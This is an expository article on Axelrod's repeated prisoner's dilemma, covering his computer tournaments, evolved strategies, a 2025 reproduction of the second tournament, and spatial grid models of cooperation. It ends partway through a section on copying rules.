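# Cooperation in simulated populations: Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma models, context preservation and real social norms

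## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and simulated populations

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game that social scientists, biologists and philosophers use to study cooperation. Each player gains by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. From 1980 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod published studies in which computer programs played this game repeatedly, at first in tournaments and later in simulated populations. He wanted to know how cooperation could arise among self-interested players without an authority to enforce it. With Michael Cohen and Rick Riolo, colleagues at the University of Michigan, he later found that cooperation could last in a simulated population whose members kept the same partners, even as they changed their behaviour. They called this persistence of partnerships context preservation.

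The game is older than Axelrod's work. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with an interest in nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the name and the story, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves the time. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences.

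### The single game

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gave each of the four payoffs a letter. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects on a cooperating partner, and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to that partner. Two cooperators each receive the reward R, and two defectors each receive the punishment P. With his usual numbers, a player's own points are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
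|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns more points whatever the partner does, so game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. The partner faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

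Two conditions define the dilemma: the payoffs must be ordered T > R > P > S, and 2R must be greater than T + S, which with these numbers is 6 > 5. Without the second condition, two players could do as well or better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. Here turn-taking earns each of them an average of 2.5 points per move, while steady cooperation earns 3.

The points can stand for almost anything, and the two players' rewards need not be comparable. In one of Axelrod's examples, a journalist gets another inside story, while the official who leaks it gets a policy argument presented in a favourable light. "Cooperation" doesn't imply moral approval, since two firms that jointly keep prices high at their customers' expense are also cooperating.

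The model puts much tighter limits on what players may do. They cannot make binding threats or promises, find out how a partner has treated third parties, walk away, or change each other's payoffs. Axelrod ruled out these options on purpose because he wanted to study the hard case. As a result, the basic model leaves out several ways people actually deal with such problems, including talking, gossiping and leaving.

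### Playing again with the same partner

In an iterated game, the same two players meet several times and can respond to what happened before. A strategy is a rule that determines a player's move, or the probability of a move, from the history of play. The two most important strategies here are Always Defect, in which a player defects on every move, and Tit for Tat, in which a player cooperates on the first move and then copies the partner's previous move. Tit for Tat won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments.

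Hochberg relates in *Complexity in the Evolution of Cooperation* that the biologist Robert Trivers had already used repetition in 1971 to show how unrelated individuals who return each other's help could keep cooperation going. But repetition is not always enough to make cooperation rational. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten times. Both defect on the tenth move, because there are no later moves for it to affect. Nothing they do on the ninth move can then change the tenth, so both defect on the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first move. This argument, called backward induction, requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, and to stay certain even after watching the other cooperate when the theory predicts defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a slight doubt about the other player's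 rationality can make frequent cooperation rational. In practice, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

Axelrod left the end of the game uncertain. He gave each move a weight w, between 0 and 1, relative to the move before it. The weight is below 1 because people care less about later gains than about present ones, and because any relationship may end. If players value later points as highly as present ones, w is the probability that there will be another move. The shadow of the future is the effect of those expected later moves on a player's best choice now.

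Whether cooperating with Tit for Tat scores more than always defecting depends on w. One point on every move is worth 1 + w + w² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − w). At w = 0.9 that is 10, so two Tit for Tat players, who each get 3 points a move, score 30 each. A player who always defects against Tit for Tat gets 5 points on the first move and 1 on each later move, for a total of 5 + 9 = 14. At w = 0.1, cooperation scores about 3.3 and constant defection about 5.1. The two totals are equal at w = 0.5, though cooperation needs a higher w to match some other ways of playing against Tit for Tat.

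Even when w is large, no single strategy is best against every partner. The best reply to a partner who always defects is always to defect, but if a partner cooperates until the first defection and then never cooperates again, the best reply at high w is never to defect. Because a strategy's score depends on the strategies it plays against, later work moved from pairs of players to populations.

### Four moves

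The simulations of Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod (2001), in *The Role of Social Structure in the Maintenance of Cooperative Regimes*, use games of exactly four moves, which the three researchers chose as short enough to make cooperation difficult but still possible. When Tit for Tat meets Always Defect, the game goes like this:

| Move | Tit for Tat plays | Always Defect plays | Points to Tit for Tat | Points to Always Defect |
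|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | defect | defect | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | defect | defect | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | defect | defect | 1 | 1 |
| Average per move | | | 0.75 | 2 |

The Tit for Tat player loses, 3 points to 8. It can't outscore its partner in any game because it never defects first. But two Tit for Tat players cooperate throughout and average 3 points each per move, while two Always Defect players average 1.

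These four averages (3, 2, 0.75 and 1) show that a cooperator's success depends largely on whom it meets. If a share x of everyone's partners play Tit for Tat and the rest play Always Defect, a Tit for Tat player averages 3x + 0.75(1 − x) and a defector averages 2x + (1 − x). The Tit for Tat player does better when x is above one fifth and worse when x is below it, so a lone Tit for Tat player among defectors does worse than they do.

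### A population that learns by copying

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many separate agents follow rules and the researcher observes what they produce together. In the models of cooperation, each agent has a strategy and plays games with other agents over many periods. At the end of each period, the agent compares its average score with the scores of the agents it has met. If the best of them scored higher, it adopts that agent's strategy for the next period.

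A Tit for Tat agent that has just averaged 0.75 against a defector that averaged 2 will therefore become a defector. Defection spreads because agents that used it scored well, not because they persuaded others. A strategy disappears when no agent holds it.

Copying alone only changes how common the original strategies are, so new strategies come from mistakes. Cohen and colleagues describe a strategy by three probabilities of cooperating: y on the first move, p after the partner has cooperated, and q after the partner has defected. Tit for Tat is (1, 1, 0) and Always Defect is (0, 0, 0). Agents sometimes misjudge whether another agent did better than they did, and sometimes one of the three probabilities changes at random during copying. A defector's q might change from 0 to 0.3, for example, producing an agent that sometimes forgives a defection. Axelrod, Riolo and Cohen argue in *Beyond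 Geography* (2002) that these errors increase the population's potential to adapt.

Traditional game theory assumes that players are rational, know each other to be rational, and can calculate without limit. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, sided with Herbert Simon's objection that people have limited knowledge and time, and so tend to rely on rules of thumb or imitate someone who seems to be doing well. The simulated agents are an extreme case, since they have no expectations about the future and therefore do not reason by backward induction. A strategy with delayed benefits survives because the benefits arrive, and no agent has to foresee them.

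The four-move game favours cooperation because the agents' strategies cannot include a plan to cheat at the end. A player who cooperates three times with a Tit for Tat partner and defects on the fourth move collects 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14 points, against 12 for cooperating throughout. This gain is the first step of the unravelling argument. But y, p and q refer only to the opening move and to the partner's previous move, so no combination of them can single out move four.

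### Two ideas of what a norm is

Whether a population in which nearly everyone cooperates has a norm of cooperation depends on how a norm is defined. Under Axelrod's behavioural definition from 1986, a norm exists where people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when they do not. An observer can apply this test without knowing what anybody thinks. It fits the simulations well, because in a population of Tit for Tat players, the players usually cooperate and answer a defection with a defection. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak also treat enforcement as essential in *The Evolution of Norms*, arguing that a rule is "completely discretionary" if nobody is ever punished for breaking it.

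The rival view holds that a norm consists partly of people's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's version of this view. In her account, people follow a social norm only if they believe that enough others conform (empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to conform, and may punish them if they do not (normative expectations).

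Supporters of this view often start with tooth brushing, which people do regularly, but not because others do it. The example works against anyone who equates norms with regular behaviour, but mostly not against Axelrod's definition, which also requires punishment. The Ik, a people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine, are a harder case for that definition. Starving hunters went out alone to avoid sharing what they killed. An observer would have seen little sharing, yet going out alone makes sense only if the hunters still thought that others would expect a share.

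The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have only two moves, so defection has to serve as both the offence and the punishment. Someone who sees a single defection cannot tell which it was. In a simulation the researcher can look up the agent's strategy, but this shows only that the agent responds to defection, not that it treats the defection as a breach of anything.

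In Bicchieri's account, a norm also changes the game itself. People who know of a cooperative norm, and have the right expectations, come to prefer cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod's framework keeps the dilemma and explains cooperation by repetition. By Bicchieri's standard, a population of agents made up of three probabilities could not have a norm, however well its members cooperated.

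### From simulated agents to people

The modelers have been fairly careful not to claim that cooperation surviving in a simulated population explains why people cooperate. Cohen and colleagues describe their results as only an "existence proof", a demonstration that lasting cooperation can arise from a given set of assumptions. Axelrod likewise wrote that the purpose of such simulations is to illuminate basic principles more than to represent any real case accurately. He also cautioned that a simulation, unlike a theorem, covers only the parameter values that somebody has tried.

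Writers still move quickly from such models to claims about people. Nautilus introduces *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All*, an interview with the physicist Alexandre Morozov, by saying that his recent model suggests cooperation needs no special rules or genetic ties, only some ability to recognise others and some preferences among them. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, argue that the game has largely failed to explain anything of interest to social science or biology, and that its most famous success, Axelrod's account of truces in the trenches of the First World War, is greatly overstated. Axelrod maintains that the theory has inspired a good deal of empirical work, which found cooperation through reciprocity among individuals, nations and animals. Both views could be right, since reciprocity may be common even if the model doesn't explain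 it.

One of Axelrod's own examples is the United States Senate. Senators help colleagues and expect help in return, and he explains this custom by their self-interest and their good chance of meeting again. In support, he notes that turnover in Congress fell from about 40 percent every two years in the early republic to 20 percent or less in the decades before he wrote. This fits his model but is weak evidence for it, because Bicchieri's account predicts the same trend. Senators who stay longer also have more time to learn what their colleagues expect of them. To choose between the two accounts, one would have to know whether senators face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, whether helpful habits spread because they benefited the senators who adopted them, and whether the helping would stop if senators no longer expected to meet again.

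## Axelrod's tournaments, evolved strategies and a modern reproduction

In his first study, Axelrod asked how someone should play the repeated game, a narrower question than why senators help each other. He found little guidance in earlier research. Psychologists had published hundreds of experiments, but nearly all the players were new to the game. So he asked specialists to write computer programs to play it against each other.

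### The two tournaments

Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen entries to the first tournament, and Axelrod added RANDOM, a program that cooperates or defects with equal probability. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself in a round robin. Each game lasted exactly 200 moves, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to get steadier averages. The program with the highest average score won, whether or not it outscored its partners in individual games.

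Two players who cooperate throughout a 200-move game earn 600 points each, and two who always defect earn 200 each. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat, the simplest program in the field, which won with an average of 504 points. An entry by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500.

Axelrod calls a strategy nice if it is never the first to defect, though for this tournament he didn't count defections on the last two moves. The eight nice entries took the top eight places, with averages from 472 to 504, and the best of the others averaged 401. Since the nice programs scored about 600 points against each other, their order depended on how they did against the rest, especially a program by Leslie Downing. Downing's program estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate after a cooperation and after a defection, then made the choice with the better long-term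 return. It started with both probabilities at one half, as if the partner's moves didn't depend on its own, so it always defected on the first two moves. Tit for Tat's replies led it to calculate that cooperation gave the better return, and Tit for Tat scored 597 points against it, compared with 194 for the lowest-ranked nice program.

Retaliation could also lower both programs' scores. Johann Joss entered a version of Tit for Tat that defected 10 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated. In one game against Tit for Tat, the two programs took turns retaliating after one such defection on move 6. Another on move 25 led to mutual defection for the rest of the game. The final score was 236 to 241, far below the 600 points available to each.

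At least three programs would have beaten Tit for Tat if anyone had entered them. One was Tit for Two Tats, the sample program Axelrod sent to prospective contestants to show the format. It defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, and it would have averaged 532 points.

For the second tournament, Axelrod circulated a detailed analysis of the first and advertised in magazines for computer hobbyists. He received 62 entries from six countries, and RANDOM brought the total to 63 strategies. This time the players did not know how long a game would last. Axelrod gave each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last, drew five game lengths on that basis (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves) and used the same five for every pair. Only Anatol Rapoport entered Tit for Tat, and it won again, with 434.7 points per game. Danny Champion's program scored 433.9 and Otto Borufsen's 431.8. Complete cooperation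 would have earned 453.

Some entrants had concluded from the first tournament that programs should be more forgiving, and the biologist John Maynard Smith submitted Tit for Two Tats. Others set out to exploit forgiving programs. David Gladstein's Tester defected on the first move to test whether its partner would retaliate. If the partner ever did, Tester cooperated once as an apology and then played Tit for Tat. Otherwise it cooperated twice and then defected on every other move. Because Tester never defected twice in a row, Tit for Two Tats never retaliated against it. Tit for Two Tats would have won the first tournament but finished 24th in the second, and Tester finished 46th.

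### Explaining the wins

Axelrod credited Tit for Tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. The evidence is strongest for niceness. In the second tournament, 14 of the top 15 programs were nice, and 14 of the bottom 15 were not. But Axelrod later showed that niceness alone was not enough, using permanent retaliation, a strategy that cooperates until its partner first defects and then always defects. It finished last among the 39 nice entries in the second tournament. Some programs defected occasionally to test whether the other player would retaliate. This triggered permanent retaliation, and both sides then defected for most of the remaining game.

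The evidence that clarity helped is weaker. Short programs did no better on average than long ones. Axelrod acknowledged that Tit for Tat may have benefited because some entrants expected to meet it and wrote programs that would cooperate with it. If so, it was clear to the people writing the programs rather than to the programs themselves.

To test whether Tit for Tat's second win depended on the mix of entries, Axelrod picked five programs such that a strategy's scores against them predicted most of its overall score. He then recalculated the standings six times. Five of the recalculations each made the kind of opponent represented by one of these programs five times as common, and the sixth gave the same extra weight to the part of the scores that the five programs didn't explain. Tit for Tat won five of these hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other, which was won by a program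 that had finished 49th in the real one. This is good evidence that the win did not depend on the exact proportions of the entries, but all six versions used the same programs.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, changed the format instead. They divided the fifteen programs of the first tournament into three groups of five, sent the top scorer from each group to a final, and repeated this for every possible grouping. Tit for Tat won only 11 percent of the time. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 percent, and a program that Amnon Rapoport, a co-author of the 2015 paper, had entered in 1979 with William Stein won 25 percent.

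This is probably because the two programs defected at the end of the game. In the original scores, each earned 600 points to its partner's 595 against most other nice programs, which is what a player gets by cooperating for 198 moves and defecting on the last two. Five points hardly matter in a full round robin, but they can decide a final between three nice programs. This strategy works only when players know the length of the game, which they did not in Axelrod's second tournament.

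Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by games won, which puts Tit for Tat last because it can never outscore a partner. This objection is less convincing, because if players care only about outscoring their partners, one side's gain is the other's loss and they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Letting successful strategies spread

Axelrod next asked what would happen if people dropped unsuccessful programs and entered more copies of successful ones. He did not need to run any new games, because he already knew how every strategy scored against every other. Write xᵢ for strategy i's share of the population and aᵢⱼ for its score against strategy j. Its average score is then

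sᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼaᵢⱼ,

and its share in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢsᵢ / Σₖ xₖsₖ.

A strategy's share therefore grows if it scores above the population average. In a population split equally between Tit for Tat and Always Defect, Tit for Tat averages 1.875 points per move in the four-move game and Always Defect averages 1.5. Tit for Tat's share therefore rises from 50 to about 56 percent in one generation. Its average score then rises because it meets more Tit for Tat players.

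When Axelrod applied this rule to the second tournament, the bottom third of the entries had almost vanished by the fiftieth generation. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, lasted longer. It resembled Tit for Tat but defected on move 37, and then more and more often unless its partner retaliated at once. Its share grew for about two hundred generations, but the programs it exploited were disappearing, and by the thousandth generation it had died out too. Tit for Tat led throughout, and at the end it was still growing faster than any other strategy.

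Harrington's program shows that a strategy can rank high in a tournament by exploiting opponents that would not survive for long. But Axelrod's procedure could not introduce new strategies, so he called it ecological rather than evolutionary.

### Breeding new strategies

In *Evolving New Strategies*, Axelrod (1987) generated new strategies with a genetic algorithm, a search method that the computer scientist John Holland modelled on biological reproduction. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, gives the better ones more offspring, and builds each offspring from parts of its parents, with occasional random changes.

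Axelrod considered strategies that respond to the last three moves. Each move has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible three-move histories. A strategy needs one "gene" for each history, marked C for cooperate or D for defect. Six more genes supply an imaginary history for the start of the game, when there are no earlier moves. A string of seventy Cs and Ds therefore defines a strategy, and there are 2⁷⁰ (about 10²¹) such strings. In Tit for Tat's string, the gene is C for every history in which the partner has just cooperated and D for all the others.

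Each run began with 20 random strings. Every strategy played 151-move games against eight programs from the second tournament, which Axelrod had chosen and weighted to represent the whole field. A strategy with an average score mated once, one that scored a standard deviation above average mated twice, and one that scored a standard deviation below average did not mate. The algorithm made two offspring by cutting both parents' strings and exchanging the pieces, an operation called crossover. It also changed one gene at random in about half of the offspring. Axelrod carried out 40 runs of 50 generations each.

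The typical strategy at the end of a run scored about as well as Tit for Tat and, 95 percent of the time, made the choice Tit for Tat would have made. It had evolved three habits that nobody had put into the initial strings: it kept cooperating while cooperation was mutual, retaliated against an unprovoked defection, and resumed cooperating when its partner did.

In 11 of the 40 runs, the median strategy scored at least 450 points, substantially more than Tit for Tat's 428. These strategies were not nice, because they defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second. They used the partner's reply to find out whether it could be exploited. They exploited one of the eight opponents, lost some cooperation with two others and reached mutual cooperation with most of the rest. No program in the tournament had managed this. Axelrod doubted that they would do well elsewhere, since in an ecological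 simulation they would drive out the opponent they were exploiting.

The other 29 runs may have missed these strategies because reciprocity became established first. In a population that cooperates from the start, a mutant that opens with a defection is punished immediately, and it probably lacks the other genes it would need to make use of its partner's reply. Crossover seems to have helped the search, since only 5 of 40 runs produced populations that clearly beat Tit for Tat when each offspring had one parent.

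Axelrod carried out ten further runs in which twenty strategies, random at the start, all played each other instead of the eight fixed programs. At first cooperation declined, because few partners responded to it and defectors scored best. After ten or twenty generations, some strategies began to return cooperation without letting defectors exploit them for long. These strategies did very well when they met each other, and reciprocity became established as cooperation spread.

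### Running the original programs again

For decades nobody could rerun the tournaments to check them. The code for the first is lost. Most of what survives from the second is a file of the competing Fortran programs, posted on a University of Michigan website. The final version of the code that Axelrod used for his published results is missing.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs to run on modern computers with minimal changes to the code, and wrote software that let them play in a modern tournament. Because they ran the original code, they did not have to reconstruct strategies from incomplete descriptions. They kept Axelrod's payoffs and five game lengths, and ran the tournament 25,000 times because some programs make random choices, so the result of a single run depends partly on luck.

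Tit for Tat won about 63 percent of the repetitions, and Borufsen's program (k42r in the code) won about 31 percent. Their average scores were close, at 2.878 and 2.861 points per move. Tit for Tat was therefore the most likely winner in 1980, but with different random numbers there was more than a one in three chance that another program would have won.

k42r mostly plays like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 moves it also checks how often its partner has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the partner seems to be playing at random or defecting most of the time.

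Most programs finished within three places of their original rank, but Champion's fell from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found a bug in it. The program counts its partner's cooperative moves and becomes less forgiving if there are too few, but it never sets the count to zero at the start of a game. When games run in succession, the count can carry over and make the new partner look more cooperative than it is. Nobody knows whether this affected the 1980 results, since Axelrod may have run each game separately. Knight and colleagues corrected the bug for their own runs. They also tried a version written from Axelrod's published description, and Champion's program still changed rank more than any other leading entry.

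### Mistakes and new opponents

In the tournaments, players always made the move they intended and saw their partner's move correctly. Researchers call a small chance of a move coming out wrong "noise". If one of two cooperating Tit for Tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting. Each now averages 2.5 points per move instead of 3. The next mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection. In a long enough game, the pair spends a quarter of its moves in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternating defection, so each player averages 2.25 points per move, no better than if both chose at random.

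Axelrod had tested a version of this problem by rerunning the first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misread its partner's move. Tit for Tat still won. He explained that many of its rivals were less forgiving and had even more trouble returning to cooperation.

Knight and colleagues got a very different result when they gave each intended move in the second tournament a 1 percent chance of being reversed. Tit for Tat dropped to 28th, and a program that had originally finished 47th won. The average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 percent. Tit for Tat cooperated on 70 percent of its moves and the winner on 61 percent. The two tests involved different opponents and different kinds of mistake, so Axelrod's result could be correct and still not apply to the second field. The comparison is also a little unfair to the entrants of 1980, who might have written more error-tolerant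 programs if they had known about the noise.

The best remedy for noise depends on the opponents. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that a generous Tit for Tat, which leaves some defections unpunished, works very well against players that have not adapted to noise. Against players that have adapted, they favoured a contrite version, which does not retaliate when it is punished for defecting by mistake.

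Knight and colleagues also added 209 newer strategies from a public software library, for a total of 272. The ranks of the original top three show how much the conditions mattered:

| Program | 1980 | Reproduction | With 1% noise | Among 272 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 | 28 | 57 |
| Champion's program | 2 | 12 | 44 | 85 |
| Borufsen's program (k42r) | 3 | 2 | top 10 | 16 |

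Eleven of the top sixteen strategies in the large field came from machine learning. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes such strategies as mostly deterministic and able to use many rounds of memory. Like the best strategies from Axelrod's genetic algorithm, the leaders cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Axelrod had advised players not to envy a partner's score or be too clever. Knight and colleagues find that the winners better fit rules that include being "a little envious" and allow cleverness.

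The original field of the second tournament suited Tit for Tat because, after its success in the first, many entrants wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with strategies like it. As a result, three quarters of all moves were cooperative, and the leading programs cooperated almost perfectly with each other, so there was little to gain from a more elaborate strategy. Knight and colleagues reran the tournament with every combination of one to four extra entrants from the library, nearly 79 million tournaments in all. Tit for Tat still won between 61 and 85 percent of them, depending on the number added. It lost its advantage when the newcomers outnumbered the original entries by more than three to one.

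### What a tournament can test

A strategy's rank in a tournament depends on which opponents take part. The game theorist Ken Binmore credits Axelrod as a pioneer, but rejects his claims for Tit for Tat and criticises him for turning to complicated simulations before seeing what theory could do. The later tournaments support Binmore on Tit for Tat. Even the winner of a larger tournament could be displaced by later rivals, since mathematicians have proved that no strategy is permanently stable. The tournaments researchers now hold between language models have the same limits.

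A round robin also makes every program play every other for the same number of moves, whereas a senator works with some colleagues far more than with others. In Axelrod's ecological simulation, strategies became more or less common but still met in proportion to their numbers. In his evolving population of twenty, everyone played everyone. None of these designs can show whether cooperators do better when they mostly meet each other, or whether it helps if partners stay together while their strategies change. To find out, researchers have to give each agent particular partners and compare the results when those partners stay the same and when they change.

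## Simulations of players on a grid

The simplest way to give players particular partners is to place them on a grid and let them meet only their neighbours. Axelrod tried this near the end of *The Evolution of Cooperation*. In his territorial model, each player has four neighbours, to the north, east, south and west, and plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with each. Its score is its average over the four games. If any neighbour scored higher, the player then adopts the strategy of the highest-scoring neighbour, choosing at random in a tie. Strategies can therefore spread from cell to cell even though players never move.

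A cell can represent something other than a physical place. In one of Axelrod's examples, each cell is a soft drink with a certain amount of sugar and caffeine, and its neighbours are the drinks with slightly more or less of either.

### Axelrod's territories

Axelrod filled a 14-by-18 grid with the 63 strategies from his second tournament, giving each strategy four cells. He joined opposite edges so that every player had four neighbours, and ran the simulation ten times from different random arrangements. Each run stopped changing after 11 to 24 generations. By then every strategy that was not nice had disappeared, and the survivors all cooperated with each other.

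Tit for Tat grew from four cells to an average of 17, but five other strategies did better. The most successful, a program by Rudy Nydegger that had finished only 31st in the tournament, ended with an average of 40 cells. Five of the 24 strategies that were not nice "apologised" so profusely for defecting against Nydegger's program that it scored more than it would have from unbroken mutual cooperation. In the tournament, these gains were too rare to make up for its poor results against other opponents. On the grid, a single apologetic neighbour could make it the best scorer in the area, and the players around it then copied it.

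The grid therefore changed which cooperative strategy did best, but cooperation had already succeeded without a grid when Tit for Tat came out ahead in the ecological simulation.

Axelrod also proved that every collectively stable strategy is territorially stable. In his terms, a strategy is collectively stable if, when everyone uses it and anyone may meet anyone, no lone newcomer can score more against the natives than they score against each other. It is territorially stable if, when everyone on a grid uses it, no lone newcomer can eventually convert every cell.

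The proof shows that each of the newcomer's four neighbours has another neighbour who is surrounded entirely by natives and scores at least as much as the newcomer. The newcomer is therefore never the single best player to copy, so its strategy cannot take over.

This theorem covers only a single newcomer, not a group, and it shows only that a strategy is no harder to protect on a grid. It also applies to Always Defect, which is collectively stable however much the future matters.

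Tit for Tat loses this protection when the future matters too little. Axelrod set w at one third and the payoffs T, R, P and S at 56, 29, 6 and 0, then put one Always Defect player among Tit for Tat players. Over 19 generations the defectors spread in an intricate pattern, with long borders and islands of cooperators that they had bypassed. The scores help explain this pattern. A Tit for Tat player surrounded by its own kind averages 43.5 points per game. A defector with three Tit for Tat neighbours averages 46.5, so those neighbours copy it, but a defector with only two averages 34, and its neighbours usually don't copy it. Defection therefore spreads where a defector sticks out into cooperative territory and tends to stall elsewhere.

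### Cooperation without memory

Martin Nowak and Robert May's *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (1992) simulates players who, unlike those in Axelrod's territories, cannot retaliate. Each player either always cooperates or always defects, and remembers nothing. In a randomly mixing population, defectors would always score more and cooperation would die out. Nowak and May wanted to know whether cooperation could last if players met only their neighbours.

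They simplified the payoffs so that only one number varies. Two cooperators get 1 point each, a defector gets b points from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. The temptation b is greater than 1. (In a strict prisoner's dilemma, two defectors must get slightly more than an exploited cooperator does, but adding a tiny payoff for them makes no important difference.)

In each generation, every player plays once with each of its eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and adds up its points. All players then update at the same time, each adopting the behaviour of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Nothing is random after the starting arrangement is set.

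Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, analyses a version of this model by comparing scores at the edges of small blocks. Take b = 1.62 and a square of nine cooperators, three by three, surrounded by defectors. The scores for one update are these:

| Player | Own score | Best neighbour's score | Next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator in the centre | 8 | 5 (cooperator) | cooperates |
| Cooperator in the middle of a side | 5 | 8 (cooperator) | cooperates |
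| Cooperator at a corner | 3 | 8 (cooperator) | cooperates |
| Defector facing the middle of a side | 3b = 4.86 | 5 (cooperator) | cooperates |
| Defector facing the end of a side | 2b = 3.24 | 5 (cooperator) | cooperates |
| Defector diagonally outside a corner | b = 1.62 | 3.24 (defector) | defects |

Three defectors on each side start to cooperate, so the block grows from 9 cooperators to 21 and fills a five-by-five square except for its corners. The cooperators at the corners of the original block had scored lower than most of the defectors around them, but they kept cooperating because their neighbours included the centre player, who had scored 8. A square of four cooperators has no player with such a high score and would vanish at this temptation. A lone cooperator disappears at the first update for any value of b.

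The same comparison applies to larger blocks. Along a straight border, a cooperator scores 5 and the defector facing it scores 3b, so cooperators advance if b is below 5/3. A defector at the corner of a large block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 5b. Those cooperators also have a cooperating neighbor with the full 8 points, so defection spreads there only if b is above 8/5.

When the temptation to defect, b, is between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators gain along straight borders and defectors gain at corners. Clusters of both kinds grow, collide and break up, and from most starting arrangements the share of cooperators stays close to 30 percent. Below 8/5, cooperators occupy most of the grid, and at b = 1.55 the defectors form a thin, irregular network among them. Above 5/3, defectors take over most of the grid, and at b = 1.70 cooperators survive only in a few motionless clusters.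 Both below 8/5 and above 5/3, the final share of cooperators depends strongly on the starting arrangement.

In the 1992 version, each player also played against itself, which makes sense if a cell stands for an organised group. This adds 1 to every cooperator's score. The two comparisons become 6 against 3b and 9 against 5b, so both kinds of cluster grow when b is between 1.8 and 2. In that range, the share of cooperators settled near 31.8 percent from almost any starting state.

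Cooperators last in this model because those inside a cluster meet mostly other cooperators, while defectors can exploit only those at its edge. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, call this positive assortment, which means that cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. In their view, essentially every mechanism that promotes cooperation works this way, including Tit for Tat.

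### The dispute over timing

Simultaneous updating needs something like a shared clock, so that every player changes at the same time. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that social systems seldom have one. People act at different times, on information that may be out of date.

To test whether simultaneous updating mattered, Huberman and Glance reran one of Nowak and May's examples, a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators with a single defector in the middle. With simultaneous updating, they obtained the same symmetrical, changing pattern. Then they let players update one at a time in random order, at the same average rate. Within about a hundred generations, everyone was defecting. They reported that this happened whenever the starting population included at least one defector.

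The scores at a straight border may explain why timing matters. With b = 1.62 and no self-play, a defector at the border scores 4.86, sees a cooperator with 5 and starts to cooperate. If the whole row switches together, the border moves forward and stays straight. If only one player switches, the defectors on either side now have four cooperators to exploit instead of three, and each scores 6.48. The best cooperator the new cooperator can see has only 6, so it goes back to defecting at its next turn unless something else changes first. In the version with self-play, the same thing happens at every b between 1.8 and 2.

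Huberman and Glance also tried one-at-a-time updating with delayed scores, so that players reacted to how their neighbours had done some time before. More cooperation survived when the delay was longer. Delays in real populations could therefore restore some of the cooperation lost under one-at-a-time updating, although nobody had shown that they were long enough.

Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in *Spatial Games and the Maintenance of Cooperation* (1994). They tested updating in continuous time, irregularly scattered players, and rules under which the highest scorer did not always win a cell. The symmetrical patterns disappeared, but cooperators and defectors coexisted over a broad range of temptation payoffs.

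Both sides could be right because they were mostly discussing different values of b. Huberman and Glance don't state their value, but the pattern they reproduced belongs to the range between 1.8 and 2, where the balance between the two kinds of cluster is delicate. Nowak later gave an example in which nine cooperators spread through a population of defectors even though players update one at a time. The example sets b to 1.59 and players do not play themselves. Under that rule the delicate range runs from 8/5 to 5/3, so the example falls just below it. Huberman and Glance had shown that the most striking patterns depend on all players updating at the same time, but not that cooperation on a grid always does.

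### Other ways of copying

*Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) compared the two kinds of timing over a wide range of payoffs, with four or eight neighbours and three rules for copying. Under the first rule, players copied the best scorer. Under the second, they copied only neighbours who had scored higher, and were more likely to do so when the difference was larger. Under the third, the probability of copying a player was proportional to that player's score, so players sometimes gave up a better strategy for a worse one.

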